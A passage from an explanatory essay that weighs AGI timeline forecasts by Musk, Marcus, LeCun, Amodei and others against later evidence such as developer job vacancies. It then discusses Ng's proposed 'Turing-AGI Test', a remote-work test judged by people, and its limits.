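PYMNTS reports Musk's forecast, and Marcus made his in a list of predictions for 2026. Holdren and Smith gave a rough probability, so one surprise could not strictly prove them wrong. If 2037 passes without AGI, LeCun will have been right to say "decades", but that will not show that anyone who meant centuries was right.

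Forecasts of rapid progress should also be checked against events, and their deadlines arrive sooner. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Fortune. NDTV reports that the job site Indeed found that US vacancies for software developers rose by nearly 15% between February 2025 and June 2026, while vacancies overall fell by 7%. Vacancies don't measure who writes the code, but employers would be unlikely to advertise for more developers if they expected to need none by January 2027.

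People can't judge whether AGI arrived by any of these dates unless they agree beforehand on what counts as AGI. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026), written by a sceptic, makes the most useful proposal, a "Turing-AGI Test". A judge designs several days of work that somebody could do remotely, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system has a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, so companies can't prepare for it as they can for a published benchmark.

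Testing one job with one judge would prove little about generality, so a convincing test would need many judges and many occupations. The test also leaves out driving a truck, since everything happens through a computer. A system could therefore pass it and still fail Ng's own definition of AGI, and he would have to say whether his "many decades" were over or had referred only to driving. If a system passed across a wide range of jobs before April 2037, without hidden human help, LeCun's "decades" would be very hard to defend. If companies enter every year and keep failing in the same places, the sceptics will have better evidence for a long wait than they had in 2017.
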